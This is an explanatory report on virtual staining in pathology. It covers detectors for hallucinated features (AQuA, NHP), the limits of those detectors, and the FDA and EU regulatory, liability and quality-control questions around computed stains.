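| Cause | Example | Covered by AQuA's tests on virtual stains? |
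|---|---|---|
| Poor training | Training stops too early or uses too few slides | Yes |
| Ambiguous input | The source image lacks the detail that would settle the answer | No, such errors by a good copy count as acceptable |
| Underspecification | A finished network has learned the wrong rule | No, for the same reason |
| Unfamiliar slides | Another laboratory prepares the tissue differently | No |
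| Deliberate attack | Someone alters the input invisibly | No |

The "too few slides" case comes from a network that Huang and colleagues trained on 66 image pairs instead of about 1,000. It blurred the tissue and left out many nuclei, a different failure from that of the early copies. AQuA separated its images from good ones even though AQuA's training had not included this kind of failure. AQuA can therefore recognise more than one kind of bad network, but this still tests only whether it can detect bad networks.

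### AQuA and the pathologists

Huang and colleagues also compared AQuA with three pathologists, who scored the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the material between cells from 1 to 4 without seeing a chemical stain. An image with an average above 2 counted as accepted. The comparison covered only images on which the pathologists reached a consensus, 127 of kidney and 99 of lung.

AQuA accepted all 125 images from good copies and rejected all 101 from poor ones. The pathologists accepted about 98% of the good images but also some of the poor ones. When the researchers compared some of the poor images the pathologists had accepted with the chemically stained slides, the nuclei did not match, which is direct evidence that expert inspection is not a sufficient safeguard.

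The paper's claim of "superhuman" accuracy is stronger than the comparison supports. AQuA had the measured autofluorescence image, which the pathologists did not see. It had also been trained on other images made by copies of the same network, while the pathologists were rating how good the stain looked. The abstract reports 98.5% agreement with pathologists, but that figure covers only the 66 good kidney images, which left little room for disagreement.

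The test on slides from 49 sites is harder and more informative about unfamiliar laboratories. A pathologist labelled these chemically stained slides by looking for faults such as blur and pen marks, and left out 216 of 677 slides as ambiguous. After the researchers fine-tuned AQuA on ten good slides from the collection, it got about 120 of 989 images wrong. Because the faults were visible, the result doesn't show how well AQuA would find realistic hallucinations on slides from those sites.

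### Warning signs inside the network

Oh and colleagues took a different approach with their detector, the Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP). They suspected that the staining network's internal values contain signs of an error before it appears in the image.

The developer first needs a few thousand tiles with real stains, 3,000 to 7,000 in their experiments. The program compares each virtual tile with its real stain and discards the worst matches. Discarding at least three-quarters of the tiles always worked best. The remaining tiles form a bank of "safe" examples. For a new tile, the program takes the values in one layer of the staining network, averages them over the tile to get a vector z, and computes:

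confidence = −r · ‖z‖^γ

Here r is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in the bank after scaling all the vectors to the same length. The length of z before scaling is ‖z‖, and γ controls how much that length matters. When γ is zero, confidence is low if the network's internal response to a tile is unlike its response to any tile it stained well. The program chooses the layer, k and γ by trying combinations on tiles whose real stains are known, which took 97 seconds on an ordinary processor. Checking 100 new tiles takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with about three seconds to stain them.

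To measure how well this works, Oh and colleagues reject the least confident tiles and calculate how closely the others match their real stains. They repeat this for every rejection rate from 0% to nearly 100% and average the results into a value A. The rejection score is:

HRP = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A_random comes from rejecting tiles at random, and A_oracle comes from ranking them perfectly by true similarity. If random rejection left an average similarity of 0.50 and the perfect ranking left 0.70, a detector that reached 0.60 would score 50%. The score can be negative if a detector tends to reject the better tiles.

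They tested NHP on seven staining tasks, using two kinds of network for each task and training every combination ten times. For the first three tasks in the table, network A is pix2pixHD and network B is a paired model with a contrastive loss. For the others, A is CycleGAN and B is CUT. The last two columns show how well the staining network's own discriminator ranked the same tiles.

| Task | NHP, A | NHP, B | Discriminator, A | Discriminator, B |
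|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstained prostate to H&E | 49% | 37% | −33% | 0% |
| Nuclear dye to CD3 (T cells) | 51% | 49% | −31% | 16% |
| Nuclear dye to CD8 (a type of T cell) | 46% | 34% | −7% | 16% |
| H&E to ER | 69% | 62% | 3% | 1% |
| H&E to HER2 | 51% | 43% | 12% | 3% |
| H&E to PR | 69% | 58% | 9% | −26% |
| H&E to Ki67 | 67% | 48% | 25% | 4% |

NHP averaged 52%, about halfway between random rejection and a perfect ranking. The discriminator averaged −1%, about the same as random rejection, so it was useless for flagging errors. This makes sense because it was trained to judge whether an image looks real, and a hallucination can look real. Two detectors based on a CycleGAN's round-trip error also scored close to zero. They resemble AQuA in principle, but they use a single round trip and no trained classifier, so their failure does not show that AQuA would fail.

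### What NHP counts as an error

Oh and colleagues define a hallucination by three similarity scores: PSNR, LPIPS and multi-scale SSIM. The three scores agreed only moderately on which tiles were bad, with a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better definition. *CHEM* (2025), a study of hallucination in image processing generally, also finds no consensus on how to detect or quantify it.

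Such scores barely change when one dividing cell is missing but get worse when the image shifts slightly, so a misleading tile could enter the bank as a safe example and a correct one could count as a hallucination. The four breast cancer tasks have a further problem because their real stains come from neighbouring sections. A detector can score well on them by rejecting detailed tiles, where the two sections differ most, and accepting nearly empty ones. This may partly explain why three of the four gave the best results in the table.

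NHP also gives one score for a whole tile, so it can't be used to locate a few wrong cells within it. It needs access to the inside of the staining network, which a company selling a closed product might not allow. But on most of the tasks Oh and colleagues checked, it worked about as well with 100 to 200 tiles as with thousands. The exception was computing H&E from unstained prostate.

### Better networks can hide their errors better

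Developers usually report how closely a network's images match the real stains on average. Oh and colleagues compared 20 networks per dataset on this measure and on how well NHP could rank their errors. The two were negatively correlated, at −0.63 for translating H&E into ER (using PSNR) and −0.54 for CD3. In both cases, none of the five most accurate networks was among the five whose errors were easiest to detect.

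One plausible reason is that better networks make fewer crude mistakes, which are the easiest to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that network A gets 2% of tiles wrong and the detector catches 80% of the errors, while network B gets 1% wrong and the detector catches 40%. A leaves 4 undetected wrong tiles in every 1,000 and B leaves 6, so a laboratory that chose B for its accuracy would miss more errors. The pattern did not hold for every dataset and score, so a developer has to measure both a network's accuracy and how well its errors can be detected.

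### Errors that leave no trace

AQuA and NHP use only the source image and what a network computes from it, so the data processing inequality limits them just as it limits the virtual stain. If a network colours 100 identical-looking tumours negative and 30 of them carry the marker, no detector can tell which 30 are wrong.

The best possible detector could still estimate that each of these 100 negative results has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the laboratory could then run the real antibody on all of them. This would be useful, but neither AQuA nor NHP provides such a probability. Huang and colleagues expect that AQuA can be extended to virtual IHC but have tested it only on H&E, where the source image shows most of the structure and an error is likely to be inconsistent with something in it.

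### Confidence maps and calibrated uncertainty

*Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* (Ounissi, Sarbout and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with built-in warnings that computes eight stains from H&E slides of children with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. A discriminator for each stain produces a map of its confidence, which the pathologist sees with the virtual slide. The system also checks whether a new H&E slide resembles the training slides, which can catch unfamiliar slides but not errors on familiar ones. Oh and colleagues' results for discriminators are a reason for caution about the maps, though those experiments used other networks and tissues.

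A network can also learn to estimate its own error. *ImmuVis* (2026) does this for imaging mass cytometry, which measures dozens of proteins on one section using antibodies tagged with metals. For each pixel, the model predicts both the amount of a missing protein and the likely error of that prediction. The paper compares these estimates with the model's actual errors in 5,960 computed images, covering 40 markers, from head and neck cancer patients whose images were not used in training. This is easier than computing IHC from H&E, because the model predicts each protein from other measured proteins.

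Disagreement between networks may also be a better warning of errors when the training is paired. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a study of paired virtual staining of cells in which disagreement correlated with each tile's error at 0.83. The correlations were lower for all the unpaired networks in their own mouse liver study, although there they could compare disagreement only with the round-trip error.

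A doctor also has to respond sensibly to the warning. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) tested this in radiology, where readers assessed computed contrast scans together with an uncertainty map. In simple cases, the map raised readers' confidence in 39% of assessments and lowered it in 11%. In complex cases, it raised confidence in 14% and lowered it in 41%, as one would hope. But readers hardly agreed on the map's effect in a given case, with agreement of 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The map also sometimes showed high confidence in images that were clinically wrong.

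### What a detector would have to show

A laboratory needs to know how many errors a detector leaves on a slide and how many false alarms it raises. A detector can have excellent accuracy per tile while both numbers are unacceptable. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles and a well-trained network gets one of them wrong. At AQuA's false-alarm rate on lung, the pathologist would receive about 36 false alarms along with the correct one. The tile with the error looks as convincing as the others, so the pathologist could not tell which alarm was correct.

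The laboratory could respond to any alarm by chemically staining the same section, which label-free methods still allow. But at the kidney rate of about one false alarm in 532 good images, roughly 85% of error-free slides would have at least one alarm, if alarms were independent, so the laboratory would still chemically stain most of its slides. To raise a false alarm on only 5% of slides, the detector would have to wrongly reject no more than about one good tile in 20,000. A developer could instead require several alarms before rejecting a slide, but the detector would then miss errors confined to one tile, such as one affecting a small tumour.

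Developers also have to test a detector on the finished network's errors. If the detector catches all of 60 such errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. A network that gets one tile in 1,000 wrong would have to stain about 60,000 tiles to make that many errors, and someone would have to compare those tiles with real stains to find them. If the detector raised no false alarms, the same tiles would be just enough to show a false-alarm rate below one in 20,000. The amount of work helps to explain why Huang and colleagues used poor networks as a source of bad images. Developers could also erase or add cells in good virtual images, but that would test the detector only on mistakes they had thought of.

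Results from one laboratory may not carry over to another. NHP's average rejection score fell from 52% to 50% when Oh and colleagues added blur, colour changes and other faults to the input images, and to 45% when they altered the images deliberately to mislead the network. They made these faults with software, so real slides from another hospital could differ in other ways. Independent tests are rare in computational pathology. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) cites an audit of 160 studies of pathology algorithms, published between 2019 and 2021, of which only 16 tested their algorithm on an independent group of patients.

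A statistical method called conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on how often a detector misses errors. The developer sets the detector's threshold on calibration images, whose correct answers are known, so that, for example, no more than 5% of new images will be wrong without a warning. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026), which applies the method to images from inside the body, notes that the guarantee depends on the number of calibration images, assumes that new images resemble them, and holds only on average. A 5% guarantee would still hold if 2% of images of common tissue were wrong without a warning, along with 62% of images of a rare type that makes up one image in 20.

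## Trust, responsibility and approval in the clinic

As of December 5, 2026, there is no public record of any regulator in the United States, the European Union or elsewhere clearing a virtual stain for diagnosis. Companies sell the technology for research, so a hospital that diagnosed patients with it would be using it in a way the seller rules out.

### What is on the market

The U.S. record of authorized products is fairly complete. By April 28, the FDA had authorized only seven AI programs that analyse whole-slide images, according to *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that tracks FDA decisions. Four date from 2004 to 2009 and score IHC slides, and the other three analyse prostate biopsies. All seven work on chemically stained slides. Between April and June the FDA authorized 86 more AI devices of all kinds, according to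 Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), but the only two new types were for neurological classification and burn wounds. The July entries in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database include slide-viewing software, and the FDA cleared two Hamamatsu slide scanners the same week.

These lists could miss something, since the FDA says its own public list of AI devices is not exhaustive, but they match what the best-known company in the field says about its products. Megan Rothney of Pictor Labs told Buntz (2026), in *Pictor Labs launches NVIDIA-powered on-prem AI staining at USCAP 2026*, that the company sold its products for research only and was "actively evaluating regulatory pathways". Pictor Labs (2026) describes its newest product, a small computer that makes virtual stains on the customer's site, as "not for use in diagnostic procedures". The pathology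 software company Proscia has offered Pictor's stains in its Concentriq platform since September 2025. Pennic (2025), in *Proscia® Launches Virtual Staining to Transform Digital Pathology with AI*, reports that the feature is meant to move from research to clinical use.

The closest product in Europe is Invenio's NIO Laser Imaging System, which images fresh tissue during an operation without slicing or staining it, so the surgeon's team can retrieve the sample afterwards. The Rosenman Institute's *Invenio Imaging receives CE Mark for NIO Laser Imaging System* reports that it has a CE mark, which allows its sale in the EU, under the older directive on diagnostic devices. MedImaging's *Laser Imaging System Assists Intraoperative Histology* (2021) describes its pictures as pseudo-colour images computed from spectroscopy. Unlike a trained network, a fixed colour formula can't add a nucleus where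 the instrument measured nothing, so this CE mark is a poor guide to how Europe would treat such a network. Medical Device Network reports that an AI module that finds brain tumour tissue in these images can guide surgeons in the EU but is for research only in the United States.

A hospital laboratory can also develop a test itself and use it on its own patients. In March 2025, a US federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have phased in device regulation for such tests. EU law lets hospitals make their own devices if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. No laboratory appears to have announced a virtual stain as an in-house diagnostic test. This route doesn't cover software bought from a company, which remains the company's product however carefully the laboratory validates it.

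### How the FDA would judge one

The FDA treats software that reads pathology slides as part of a diagnostic test, but treats software that reads X-rays as image software. Innolitics explains that a slide scan represents a physical specimen, so the software is part of a process that includes biopsy, fixation and staining. Reviewers therefore examine the stains, scanners, laboratory protocols and disagreement among pathologists as well as the program. A virtual stain replaces one of those laboratory steps, so it would presumably be treated the same way. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA Publishes Guidance on AI and Clinical Support Software* points out that the exemption for decision-support software excludes programs that analyse medical images, so a developer couldn't avoid review by calling a virtual stain decision support.

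Two existing categories come near, and eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories*, the online text of the federal rules, sets out what each demands.

| | Slide-scanning systems | Software that assists the pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| What the category covers | Digital images of slides that a pathologist could otherwise read under a microscope | Programs that provide information about areas of a scanned slide |
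| Main clinical study | Diagnosis from the screen is no worse than from the microscope | Pathologists read slides with and without the program |
| Required warning | Examine the glass slide if in doubt | Use the program alongside the complete standard evaluation |
| Why a virtual stain fits badly | An unstained section shows almost nothing under a microscope | A stain that replaces the chemical one removes part of the standard evaluation |

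A virtual special stain shown beside a real H&E slide could fit the second category. De Haan's kidney study has roughly the required design. Label-free H&E meant to replace the chemical stain would probably need a new category, which a developer can request through the De Novo route for novel devices of low or moderate risk.

A virtual HER2 stain used to decide who gets a drug would face premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Seven of the pathology-related devices in Innolitics' count went through it, and most of them are tests tied to a specific treatment decision.

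Automated slide stainers, which virtual staining would replace, had a far easier path to market. They are in class I, the lowest-risk class, and their makers generally don't have to notify the FDA before selling them. Advocates of replacement could fairly object to this difference, since chemical stains often fail quality checks, but a laboratory can usually see those failures and repeat the stain.

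### Equivalence or accuracy

Under the rule, the recommended study for slide scanners compares screen and microscope readings with a reference, such as the original diagnosis, and counts the major discordances for each. Applied to virtual stains, this design could count correct readings as errors. Suppose the original chemical slides misled the first pathologist in 4 of 200 cases, and the virtual slides show those four correctly. A second pathologist reading the same chemical slides may well repeat the mistakes and match the reference. The virtual readings would then have four major discordances, or 2 percentage points, which is half of a 4-point margin. A reference based partly on other evidence, such as the electron microscopy in the kidney study, avoids this problem.

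Good image scores would not be enough for approval. The FDA's *Digital Pathology Program* lists the lack of standard tests linking a scanner's technical performance to its clinical performance as one of its problems, and says that final decisions still rely heavily on costly clinical studies. The gap is wider for virtual stains, where image scores must be linked to diagnoses.

Most groups would also find it hard to satisfy the rule for assisting software with the data they now have. The training cases must cover variation in fixation and slide processing. They must also come from multiple sites, but most published virtual stains each come from a single institution. The developer must measure how results vary between scanners and sites, and include enough patients from each important subgroup to estimate performance in that subgroup separately.

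### Generative AI and model updates

The FDA may also come to treat virtual stains as generative AI. On August 18, 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with a definition that covers models that emulate their input data "to generate derived synthetic content", including images (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A network that computes HER2 images fits that wording, although the College of American Pathologists illustrated the paper's relevance to pathology with chatbot-like assistants. The paper is not binding, and the FDA's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19.

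The FDA has little precedent for generative AI devices. In June the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found that the agency did not appear to have authorized any. Two weeks later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced clearance for a product that uses a language model to talk to patients.

The discussion paper rates risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A virtual stain could look deceptively safe on the first measure because it gives the pathologist a picture and no instruction, even though the next step follows almost automatically if the picture shows no HER2.

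The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For virtual stains, this would work only if monitoring could find errors that look realistic, which it mostly can't do without chemical stains for comparison.

Updates raise a separate problem because the FDA normally evaluates a device once and expects a new submission for significant changes. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in a submission, describing future changes and how they will test them. MLO's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis* describes a plan for slide-viewing software that covers new scanners, displays, file formats and browsers without a new submission each time.

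A plan like that would be riskier for a virtual stain than for a viewer. A viewer shows whatever the scanner recorded, but a staining network may misinterpret a new scanner's colours. Retraining is riskier still, because Vasiljević's kidney experiments showed that merely repeating the same training can ruin the result without any visible sign. Even a minor update could therefore produce a much worse network. The FDA's paper suggests retesting a modified device on the same capabilities as the original, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. For a virtual stain, that would mean comparing the new version with chemical stains, tissue by tissue.

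Some newer methods add another company to the supply chain. HistDiT, for example, relies on a pathology network that others trained. Covington says the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product. The agency has also asked how manufacturers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes.

### The European rules

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on human specimens, including software. According to *Techcyte's Fusion AP digital pathology platform gains CE-IVDR certification* in Pathology in Practice, the regulation raised the requirements for clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. Tests for diagnosing cancer or choosing a drug generally fall into class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and an independent certification body must assess them before sale.

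Radboudumc's *Aiosyn behaalt IVDR CE markering voor mitosetelling met AI* announces a CE mark under the IVDR, the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, for Aiosyn's software that counts dividing cells in breast cancer. Artera has a CE mark under the same regulation for its prostate and breast cancer tests. Both companies' programs analyse real stained slides and report a result that someone can compare with later evidence. The maker of a virtual stain would have to show that its images support many possible diagnoses, or limit the stain's intended use to a few.

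The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in diagnostic devices that need independent assessment. Developers will have to control the quality of their training data, keep logs, test for accuracy and design the product so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as diagnostic devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A virtual stain that reached the European market in 2027 would therefore have to satisfy the IVDR but not yet these duties.

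### What pathologists want

There appears to be no published survey of what practising pathologists would require before relying on virtual stains. Most available opinions come from developers or from pathologists who took part in developers' studies.

The closest thing to an independent list of obstacles is Crouch's review for pathologists who work on drug safety in animals, which names image quality, formal qualification, concerns about generative AI and a lack of infrastructure. Infrastructure is a serious obstacle in hospitals too. Innolitics reports that most US laboratories still make their primary diagnoses from glass slides under a microscope, so many pathologists would have to get used to diagnosing from a screen before they could consider a virtual stain.

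In the skin cancer study, Ecclestone and colleagues found that their seven dermatopathologists were as confident in diagnoses from virtual slides as in those from chemically stained ones. The pathologists didn't know which slides were virtual, so the result shows that the images looked trustworthy. The study didn't test how they would behave if they knew that a network had computed the slide and that their diagnosis would determine whether a patient had an operation.

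### Who answers for an invented feature

Suppose a virtual slide of a transplanted lung lacks many of the lymphocytes in the tissue, as in the example from Huang and colleagues. The pathologist reads the image correctly and reports no rejection, and the patient loses the lung. Negligence usually depends on what a competent pathologist would have done, and one would have read that image the same way. The pathologist could therefore defend the reading more easily than the decision to rely on a virtual slide.

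If the product was for research only, the laboratory would be the obvious party to blame for an error, because it used the product against the seller's explicit warning. Blame is harder to assign with a cleared product. The US rule for slide scanners requires the label to make the pathologist responsible for safeguards that keep the interpretation valid. That is reasonable for a scan, because the pathologist can compare it with the glass slide, but a pathologist who has only the virtual slide can't check for missing cells.

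The patient might sue the manufacturer instead. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that have passed full premarket approval. Claims over devices cleared by the easier 510(k) route are generally still allowed. A virtual HER2 stain would probably need full approval, so a patient could have fewer claims against its maker than against the maker of a lower-risk virtual stain.

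Europe, by contrast, is making it easier to hold manufacturers liable for defective software. A revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, which could well be the case for an error inside a neural network. No court anywhere appears to have ruled on a virtual stain.

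### Whether the report should say so

The FDA's labelling rules cover what the manufacturer tells the laboratory, and they don't require a pathologist's report to say that an image was computed. The AI Act requires developers of systems that generate synthetic images to mark them in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions, but an oncologist who reads "HER2 0" in a report won't see a mark inside the image file.

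Oncologists have a practical reason to want to know whether a stain was virtual. If a breast cancer doesn't respond to treatment as expected, a doctor who knows that nobody ran the antibody test can order one. A hospital asked for a second opinion would also need to know, because it may otherwise request a HER2 slide that never existed. The United States already requires a similar disclosure from laboratories that build their own tests from certain reagents, which must state in the report that the FDA has not cleared or approved the test.

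The argument against disclosing virtual staining is that reports don't usually name the scanner or the staining machine, and doctors soon stop noticing a sentence that appears on every report. This argument is strongest when virtual H&E is a preview before the real stain. It is weak when the virtual stain decides the result, because without disclosure the reader would assume that a chemical reaction had taken place.

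### Convincing pictures

The required warning for slide scanners relies on the pathologist to notice when something is doubtful. If a pathologist doubts 5% of virtual slides, and wrong slides look no more doubtful than correct ones, the pathologist will catch only one wrong slide in 20. The HER2 and AQuA experiments suggest that many wrong slides would look fine.

A hospital could reduce over-reliance on virtual stains by having the pathologist record a diagnosis from the real H&E slide before opening the virtual stain. If the virtual stain then changed the diagnosis, the pathologist would have to explain why, and the laboratory could run the chemical test on those cases first. This adds little burden, but it works only when there is a real H&E slide, which rules out label-free staining, where the first image the pathologist sees is virtual.

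From August 2028, the AI Act's oversight rules will require developers of high-risk products to help users stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. A general warning would probably do little, because a pathologist needs to know which individual slides to distrust.

### After a scanner change

Buntz reports that Pictor's on-site computer runs a fixed model and does no training in the laboratory. The network therefore can't change between updates, which prevents one kind of drift. Its input can still change when the laboratory buys a new scanner, switches glass slide suppliers or processes tissue differently.

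Scanners matter in the FDA's clearance of slide programs. All four cleared programs that Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) reviewed are cleared for use with one Philips model. Pictor demonstrated its system with Grundium scanners, and Buntz notes that Pictor had not yet explained how the system would work with the Leica, Hamamatsu and Philips machines that most laboratories own.

Drift may be harder to notice in a virtual stain than in a scan of a real slide. If a new scanner makes real slides too blue, the pathologist can see it. A staining network can turn the altered input into its usual pink and purple while losing some of the nuclei. Quality-control software doesn't solve this, because a sharp, clean scan can still lead to a wrong virtual stain. In August 2026 the FDA cleared one such program, an AI-assisted product from Leica designed to help laboratories produce good digital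 images, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026).

The options in the FDA's discussion paper include repeating the original tests from time to time and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. For a virtual stain, the clinicians would need chemical stains of the sampled cases for comparison. Suppose a laboratory makes 400 virtual slides a week and chemically stains a random 2% of the sections, or eight a week. After a scanner change, the share of seriously wrong slides rises from 2% to 6%. In ten weeks the laboratory would make 80 comparisons and expect about five errors, instead of one or two at the old rate. If it raised an alarm at five errors, it would have about an even chance of detecting the change within those ten weeks. By then it would have issued 4,000 virtual slides, with about 160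 more seriously wrong than at the old rate.

Testing before the switch is faster. The laboratory can image the same sections on both scanners and compare the two virtual slides with the chemical stain. Stain-to-stain methods make this easy, because a laboratory can keep a set of H&E slides and rescan them whenever something changes. A label-free laboratory can't reuse its test sections, because they are no longer unstained after the comparison. It needs fresh sections for every change, and it has to image them on the old scanner before removing it.

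### Staining the doubtful case

Label-free methods ease many of these worries because imaging leaves the section intact. A pathologist who doubts a virtual slide can have the same section stained chemically. Ecclestone and colleagues did this staining on their skin specimens after imaging them.

Ecclestone and colleagues note that clinical laboratories normally don't allow a second stain on the same section. A pathologist who doubts a virtual HER2 image made from an H&E slide therefore needs a new section from the block, which may have no tissue left.

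One of the main selling points of label-free staining is that the section remains available for molecular tests. But once a technician scrapes the tissue off the glass to sequence its DNA, the laboratory can no longer stain that section chemically if the virtual image is in doubt. For a very small biopsy, the laboratory may have to choose between sequencing the section and keeping it in reserve. Similarly, if one kidney section supplies virtual H&E, trichrome and Jones silver images and the pathologist doubts two of them, the section can normally take only one of the chemical stains.

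Time is another limit, because a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't wait a day or more for an antibody stain. When doctors treat suspected organ rejection immediately, the chemical stain may show a mistake only after the patient has received the wrong treatment.

All of this assumes that someone doubts the image. An automatic detector could flag suspect images, but at AQuA's published false-alarm rates, a laboratory would end up chemically staining most of its slides. Random checks find errors that nobody suspects, but they help only the patients whose sections are checked.

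Keeping chemical staining as a fallback also costs money. If a laboratory that once stained 400 slides a week needed chemical stains for only 20 of them, it would still have to keep a staining machine, fresh reagents and trained technicians. It would save on reagents but much less on staff and equipment, and its technicians may stain less well with so little practice.
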